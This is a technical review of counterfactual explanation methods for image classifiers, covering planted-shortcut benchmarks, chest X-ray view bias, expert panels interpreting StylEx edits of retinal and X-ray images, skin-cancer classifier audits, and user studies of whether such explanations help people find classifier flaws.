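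The scores of SCE's competitors also vary widely between papers from this research group. FastDiME's gain on Square was −3.3% in the first SCE tests. The accuracies that Bender, Delzer and colleagues report imply a gain of about 76%, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the fuller account of DiDAE, gives 66.3%. SCE's gain stayed between 89% and 93%. The tests differed in the strength of the shortcut and other settings, but when scores vary this much, a single table is weak evidence that a competitor can't find a feature. In the DiDAE tests, DiME reached a gain of 69.1% even though only 8% of its edits produced a flip that transferred, so an explainer that fails on most individual images can evidently still produce a useful set of pictures.

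DiDAE itself can search for a shortcut without being given a list of candidates. It edits images along each promising direction in its dictionary and decodes them. It then counts the edits that flip the real classifier's decision and whose decoded images, when re-encoded, have moved in the intended direction. One test used artificial pictures that each contain several three-digit numbers. The classifier was supposed to detect 128, but 713 had been planted as a shortcut. Out of about a thousand directions, the ones for these two numbers ranked highest, and no others flipped any decisions.

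In a test on photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, researchers planted a jet of water as the shortcut. The classifier depended on it only mildly, with 98.8% accuracy on pictures with a jet and 93.4% on those without, yet the jet ranked first among 6,144 directions. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" seemed to cause 309 flips when the researchers looked only at the codes, but only 4 remained after they decoded and checked the pictures, compared with 92 for the jet. The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers had used the same dictionary direction for the jet to select the training pictures.

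### Chest X-rays at ten levels of bias

A planted feature can also vary in strength, and a good explainer's results should vary with it. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and planted the direction of the X-ray beam as a shortcut. The beam enters from the back in a PA view, usually with the patient standing, and from the front in an AP view, often because the patient can't stand. At the lowest of ten levels of bias, 17.9% of PA training images and 9.9% of AP images showed effusion. At the highest, 81.0% of PA images and 0.6% of AP images did.

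The generator RadCF lifts and lands an image's code much as LeapFactual does. It lifts the code under the recorded view, sex, age and effusion status, then lands it with only the view changed. If the classifier's prediction also changes, the view probably influenced it.

The share of answers that changed rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, and the rank correlation between the level of bias and this share was 0.94. On real images that contained the same bias, the area under the curve stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing would not have shown how much they relied on the view.

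A biased classifier might also be more fragile in general, so that almost any alteration would change more of its predictions. To check this, Xing and colleagues altered the original images without a generator, using mirror flips, slight shifts and changes in brightness or contrast, none of which change the view. The share of changed predictions stayed flat across the ten levels, so general fragility doesn't explain the rise.

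This control doesn't cover errors made by the generator, because the control images never pass through it. Decoding each image with its view unchanged and running the classifiers on the results would test for those errors. Some of the view edits may also have altered signs of effusion. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier still found the original effusion status in 72.6% of images, compared with 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age. But the same generator made the edits for all ten classifiers, so these side effects could more easily explain part of the 11% than the rise to 47%.

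Training on the edited images also helped to remove the shortcut. At the highest level of bias, the share of changed answers fell from 59% to 12% when the training set included images with the view switched. With ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotation, it was 66%. (The 59% differs from the earlier 47% because the classifiers were trained separately, and results varied widely between training runs.) One version of RadCF made the training images and another made the test images, because a classifier might otherwise learn only to agree with one generator's edits. The two versions share a design, so they may still share some errors.

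Xing and colleagues chose one feature, the view, in advance and asked whether it mattered, which is easier than having to discover the feature, as SCE does.

### Which features the methods find and miss

Small, local features are the easiest to find. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues replaced SCE with ACE in their correction procedure, accuracy on the tagged faces reached 79.4%, almost the same as with SCE. ACE brought no improvement on Square and the tissue images, where the shortcut covers most or all of the picture. This is probably because ACE penalises every changed pixel, so repainting a whole background incurs a much larger penalty than removing a tag. An explainer can therefore leave the planted feature unchanged even when the classifier relies on it most.

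Overlapping features are even harder to separate. SCE blocks and resets regions of the picture, which helps to separate a square from its background but not a tumour from the stain that colours it. In the DiDAE tests on tissue images, SCE's diversity was 0, so its second counterfactual for an image added nothing to the first. Saliency maps also have trouble separating two features that occupy the same pixels.

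Shortcuts that correlate with the true cause are also difficult because a classifier may use both. If a classifier of blond hair gives hair colour and gender about equal weight, changing only one may not flip its prediction, because the other still supports the original class. Changing both flips the prediction reliably but doesn't show how much each one mattered. For this classifier, 96.5% of SCE's edits produced a flip that transferred, compared with 58.9% of DiDAE's, but DiDAE had the higher gain, 35.5% against 23.4%. SCE often reached the new class by adding mask-like textures to faces. Such textures can also change the prediction of a retrained copy, so they count as faithful under transfer scores.

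### A test for class association embedding

None of these tests includes class association embedding, and apparently no other published test does. The most similar method in the DiDAE tests is a diffusion autoencoder that moves every image's code in the same direction, straight across the classifier's boundary. On Square, it flipped no image in any of four training runs. For blond hair, 95.4% of its flips transferred, but it changed hair, gender and make-up together, and its average gain was only 5%. A class swap in class association embedding also changes every class feature at once, so it may do no better, although the method is trained quite differently.

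Like class association embedding, RadCF separates the properties of interest from a code for everything else. But its users supply those properties as labels, so it has no learned class-associated code to test. In one version, some information also leaked into the remaining code, from which a linear probe could recover the view with an area under the curve of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean no information.

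A suitable test could add a small grey mark to 98% of CNV retinal scans and 2% of normal ones, then train a classifier on them. A second classifier would be trained on the same scans with the mark equally common in both classes, so the mark wouldn't help it predict the class. Adding and erasing the mark directly in test scans, without a generator, would confirm how much each classifier depends on it. One set of codes, trained on the scans where the mark predicts the class, would then be used to explain both classifiers. If the explanations are faithful, the share of each saliency map's total score that falls inside the mark's outline should be high for the first classifier and near zero for the second. Swaps between two scans of the same class would serve as a control, because they pass through the decoder but shouldn't change either classifier's output. A second set of codes, trained on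 the scans where the mark is equally common, would test for the opposite error, missing a mark that the first classifier uses. If codes trained on labels describe only the data, maps from the first set should highlight the mark for both classifiers, and maps from the second set should highlight it for neither. Repeating the experiment with a slight darkening of the whole scan would test a diffuse feature, and using each target classifier as the class head would show whether that makes the explanations more faithful.

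## What have experts and users learned from these explanations?

Planted features test whether an explanation contains the right answer, but not whether a person would find it there. Studies with doctors and other users have looked at whether explanations help people predict the classifier's answers or detect a flaw in it, and whether people simply find the pictures convincing.

### Google's panel and its eight tasks

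Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used StylEx to explain classifiers for eight tasks involving photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, so they know what a correct explanation should contain. They can't normally tell a person's sex from a retina, so an explanation of a classifier that can might reveal something new.

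StylEx changes an image one attribute at a time, and its generator had 5,952 attributes. Lang and colleagues dropped the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse, unrealistic changes. They altered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and kept those that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. This left 42 attributes across the eight tasks. One expert in each field then chose 15 for detailed discussion, favouring changes that were easy to see, not redundant and physiologically plausible.

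The panel had seven members for X-rays, including a radiologist, and eight for eyes, including two ophthalmologists. It also included machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in human-computer interaction. For each attribute, the members watched five animated images and the resulting changes in the classifier's output. The clinicians first described what they saw, and the social scientists added their own notes. Everyone then read all the notes and searched the literature before a joint discussion.

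The table groups the 15 attributes by the panel's main interpretation. Each entry is a change that raised the classifier's output for the condition on the left. The second column gives the classifier's area under the curve.

| Task | Area | Known sign | Possible confounder | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (front of eye) | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection | – | – |
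| Low haemoglobin (front of eye) | 0.79 | Fainter surface vessels | Thicker eyeliner | – |
| High long-term blood sugar (front of eye) | 0.70 | – | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Paler eyelid margin |
| Smoking (retina) | 0.71 | Wider veins | – | – |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | – | – |
| Male sex (retina) | 0.94 | – | – | More visible vessels beneath the retina |
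| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle; wider space between the lungs | Darker image | – |
| Black patient (chest X-ray) | 0.96 | – | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | More conspicuous bones |

Published research was enough to identify the known signs. Lang and colleagues had also trained most of the classifiers to predict age and sex, to look for confounders. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex.

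Other interpretations depended on how the data were collected. The classifier had learned to associate a thicker pale ring around the cornea with lower blood sugar. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, and the medical experts had expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar before they knew the direction of the effect. But the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier.

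High collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black, which also went against the panel's expectations. Collarbones sit higher in AP X-rays, which hospitals often take at the bedside, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates. The panel thought one possible reason for the result was that AP images made up a smaller share of Black patients' X-rays in this data set (68.9%) than of white patients' (75.9%). It drew no biological conclusion from the bones either, because environment, nutrition and unequal access to care could all contribute to such differences.

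These cases show why a panel needs people who know where the data came from. They also show how easily a panel can explain an association in either direction. If a thicker ring had been associated with higher blood sugar, age would have seemed a good explanation for that too. Lang and colleagues therefore present the interpretations as hypotheses for later studies and say that their method was not designed to establish causes.

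Seven of the 15 attributes were known medical signs, but this share doesn't measure how often the classifiers use such signs, because physiological plausibility was one of the criteria for choosing the 15. Lang and colleagues aimed for classifiers with an area under the curve of about 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and blood sugar reached only 0.71 and 0.70. For some attributes, the experts could see that something had changed but couldn't say what it meant.

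### Two dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues went further and tested one of their findings on real images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two are smartphone apps, two come from academic research, and one is a smaller reconstruction of a competition winner.

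Their generator was a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN method that Rodríguez and colleagues used for comparison. In the original, the discriminator compares generated images with real images that have the same classifier output. This pushes the generator to imitate everything typical of those images, including features the classifier ignores. In the modified version, the discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind. This removes one reason for irrelevant changes, but the discriminator can still penalise unusual combinations of features, as in the earlier example of the blue circle.

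The generator produced a benign and a malignant version of each photograph. Comparing them with each other rather than with the original keeps viewers from misreading changes that the generator makes to every image. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version the classifier had labelled malignant, recorded which one looked more like melanoma and which attributes differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. For the remaining pairs, they used a list made from those descriptions and could add to it. The final comparison used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin.

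Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. The malignant version was usually the darker one, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, one of the academic classifiers, which had never trained on dermatoscope images and treated darker lesions in them as more benign.

The dermatologists also found differences outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots and a pink tint in the surrounding skin. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it was always associated with malignancy. It appeared most often for the reconstructed competition winner, which had trained only on images of light skin. A generator can't show whether this classifier responds to skin tone or to lighting, since either can make skin look darker. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because cameras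 often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

They could test the effect of the pink tint without a generator, because standard software can change only an image's colour. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. Both effects were in the direction expected from the dermatologists' notes. The largest shift lowered DeepDerm's output by 0.17.

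This is good evidence that colour affects the classifiers' outputs and that generated images can reveal such a flaw. The evidence for the other attributes is weaker, because no reliable tool could add or remove, say, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The counts don't measure how strongly an attribute affects a classifier, since a subtle change might alter the output a lot without either dermatologist noticing it.

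### Chest X-rays and embryos

In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) used StylEx to explain classifiers of three chest conditions. They searched along eight main directions of variation in the generator's style coordinates instead of testing each coordinate. This reduced the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes and still produced counterfactuals for 91% to 95% of images.

Radiologists first listed the signs of each disease, then looked for them in ten healthy X-rays that the generator had changed along each of the three most influential directions. They found most of the main signs. Listing the signs first made it harder to invent an interpretation afterwards. However, the radiologists didn't examine changes along directions that the classifier ignores, and those changes might have produced the same signs.

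In one counterfactual X-ray for an enlarged heart, the generative model also added a pacemaker. If the classifier relies on pacemakers, it may recognise patients whom doctors have already treated and miss those who still need a diagnosis. Adding a pacemaker to a healthy X-ray without enlarging the heart would show whether the classifier relies on pacemakers.

DISCOVER applies a similar idea to embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues designed it to find the visual properties behind a classifier's decisions and give each one its own number in the latent code (*Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement*). Changing one number then shows what a single property looks like and how it affects the classifier's output. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes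 how attribution methods can rank such numbers for an individual embryo before someone edits them one by one. According to Ben-Gurion University, the researchers worked with the company AIVF to identify the features that mattered most to a classifier of embryo visual quality.

In the embryo work, embryologists had used the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that becomes the fetus, as an explicit criterion when they labelled the training images. Yet DISCOVER didn't isolate it as a property that drives the classifier. The classifier may have learned the labels from other features, information about the inner cell mass may be spread across several numbers in the code, or DISCOVER may have missed its role.

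### Why a recognised sign is weak evidence

The same gap exists whenever a doctor recognises a medical sign in an explanation. In the earlier example of the camera's dark rim, an ophthalmologist who sees the haemorrhages disappear may conclude that the classifier relies on medically valid signs, even if it uses only the rim.

When an expert recognises a sign in an explanation, this adds little evidence that the classifier uses it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an expert recognises the sign in 95% of explanations when the classifier uses it, and in 80% when the classifier ignores it but the generator draws it anyway. If we start with a 50% belief that the classifier uses the sign, recognising it raises this to only 54%. Suppose we then edit only the sign in real images, and the output changes in 90% of cases where the classifier uses the sign and in 10% where it doesn't.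 Seeing the output change raises our belief from 54% to 91%.

Experts can also describe only features they have words for. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) discusses a study in which researchers predicted sex from hand-chosen features of the retina. Some features helped, but they explained only part of neural networks' success at this task, and it remains unclear whether the networks use them at all. In the skin-cancer audit, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts is a poor guide to how well a classifier works.

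The most direct follow-up is to change the suspected feature in the real world. DeGrave describes investigators who ran a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, on lesions before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. The lesion was the same both times, and no generator was involved that could have introduced another difference.

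To test the effect of eyeliner, researchers could similarly photograph the same eyes with and without make-up. Features inside the body are harder to alter, so researchers can instead compare subgroups of existing images, as they did for classifiers that detect a collapsed lung. Those classifiers relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after finding the condition. Comparing subgroups is a weaker test than altering one feature because the subgroups may differ in other ways.

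None of these tests shows whether a new sign is medically real. A classifier might respond to pale eyelid margins even if they are unrelated to blood sugar outside this screening programme. Testing the medical hypothesis would require measuring the eyelids and blood sugar of new patients, and the result would not depend on the classifier. The panel's literature search mostly addressed this medical question, while editing eyelids in photographs would test whether the classifier responds to pale margins.

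### A controlled test with 240 users

Panels have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the same people would have learned as much from ordinary images. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly, using generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. When the leg position was ambiguous, colour also helped to predict the animal. Block shape correlated with the animal too, but not in the ambiguous cases.

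Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute and keep the rest fixed, so they knew what the classifier had learned. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changing the colour moved the output in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it in an essentially random direction.

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can turn its features back into an image exactly. It maps an image $x$ to features $z=\varphi(x)$ and computes a score $w^\top z+b$. A counterfactual is then

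$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. There is no separately trained decoder that could add its own associations, so this method avoids the main doubt about faithfulness in class association embedding.

Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. The first group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to each animal. The second saw series of counterfactuals, and the third saw images with highlighted regions that represented automatically discovered concepts. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people who were not excluded for poor or mistaken responses.

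| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images. They helped people find the colour bias, the kind of hidden flaw an auditor wants to detect, but also led more people to suspect the background. Sixt and colleagues had planned the overall comparison in advance, but not the comparisons for single attributes. The concepts group did worse than guessing, partly because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting can't separate them.

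The participants' written answers explain the false alarms. The counterfactuals changed the background by only 0.045, compared with 0.440 for colour on the same scale. Twenty-one people noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. An exact decoder therefore wasn't enough, because users couldn't tell how large a change had to be to matter. Showing the effect of each attribute separately, as StylEx does, might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

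Some people expected every image to fit a rule, so they dismissed colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. Most of them missed the bias. People who thought in terms of probabilities coped better with such exceptions.

This task is harder than those in the earlier user studies of StylEx and DiffEx, where participants had to recognise which attribute had changed. People can do that by seeing the edit, without understanding the classifier. A stricter alternative is to have people predict the classifier's answers to new images. According to Sixt and colleagues, the *GANterfactual* team (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactuals this way. Their method makes medical counterfactuals for people without medical training. Such a test should include many images that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise anyone who knows the correct diagnosis can predict most of its answers.

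### Convincing pictures and misplaced confidence

Making these explanations realistic is easier than making them help people understand the classifier. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) found that ophthalmology experts could hardly distinguish its counterfactuals from real images. Such images could be useful for teaching even if they don't explain the classifier.

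A survey about skin lesions shows how an explanation can mislead. In *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024) used ABELE to generate examples of the class the classifier had chosen and counterexamples of another class. The 156 participants rated their confidence in the classifier's answer before and after seeing these images. Their average confidence rose from 67.69% to 77.12%.

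The classifier got nine of the ten cases right, but Metta and colleagues deliberately included one it got wrong, along with misleading examples. Confidence in this case was the lowest before the explanation, at 53.08%, and rose the most afterwards, by 21.95%, although the explanation should have lowered it. With only one wrong case, we can't tell how often this would happen, and some of the increase might have come from looking at the same image a second time.

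Participants also classified 82% of the images correctly using ABELE's examples, and those with medical training reached 91%. No group did the task without examples, so these figures don't show whether the examples helped. The medically trained participants may have partly noticed the error, since their average confidence fell from 78% in the first five cases to 56% in the wrong one, then rose to 64% in the last four.

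Users who find a flaw may not act on it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased.
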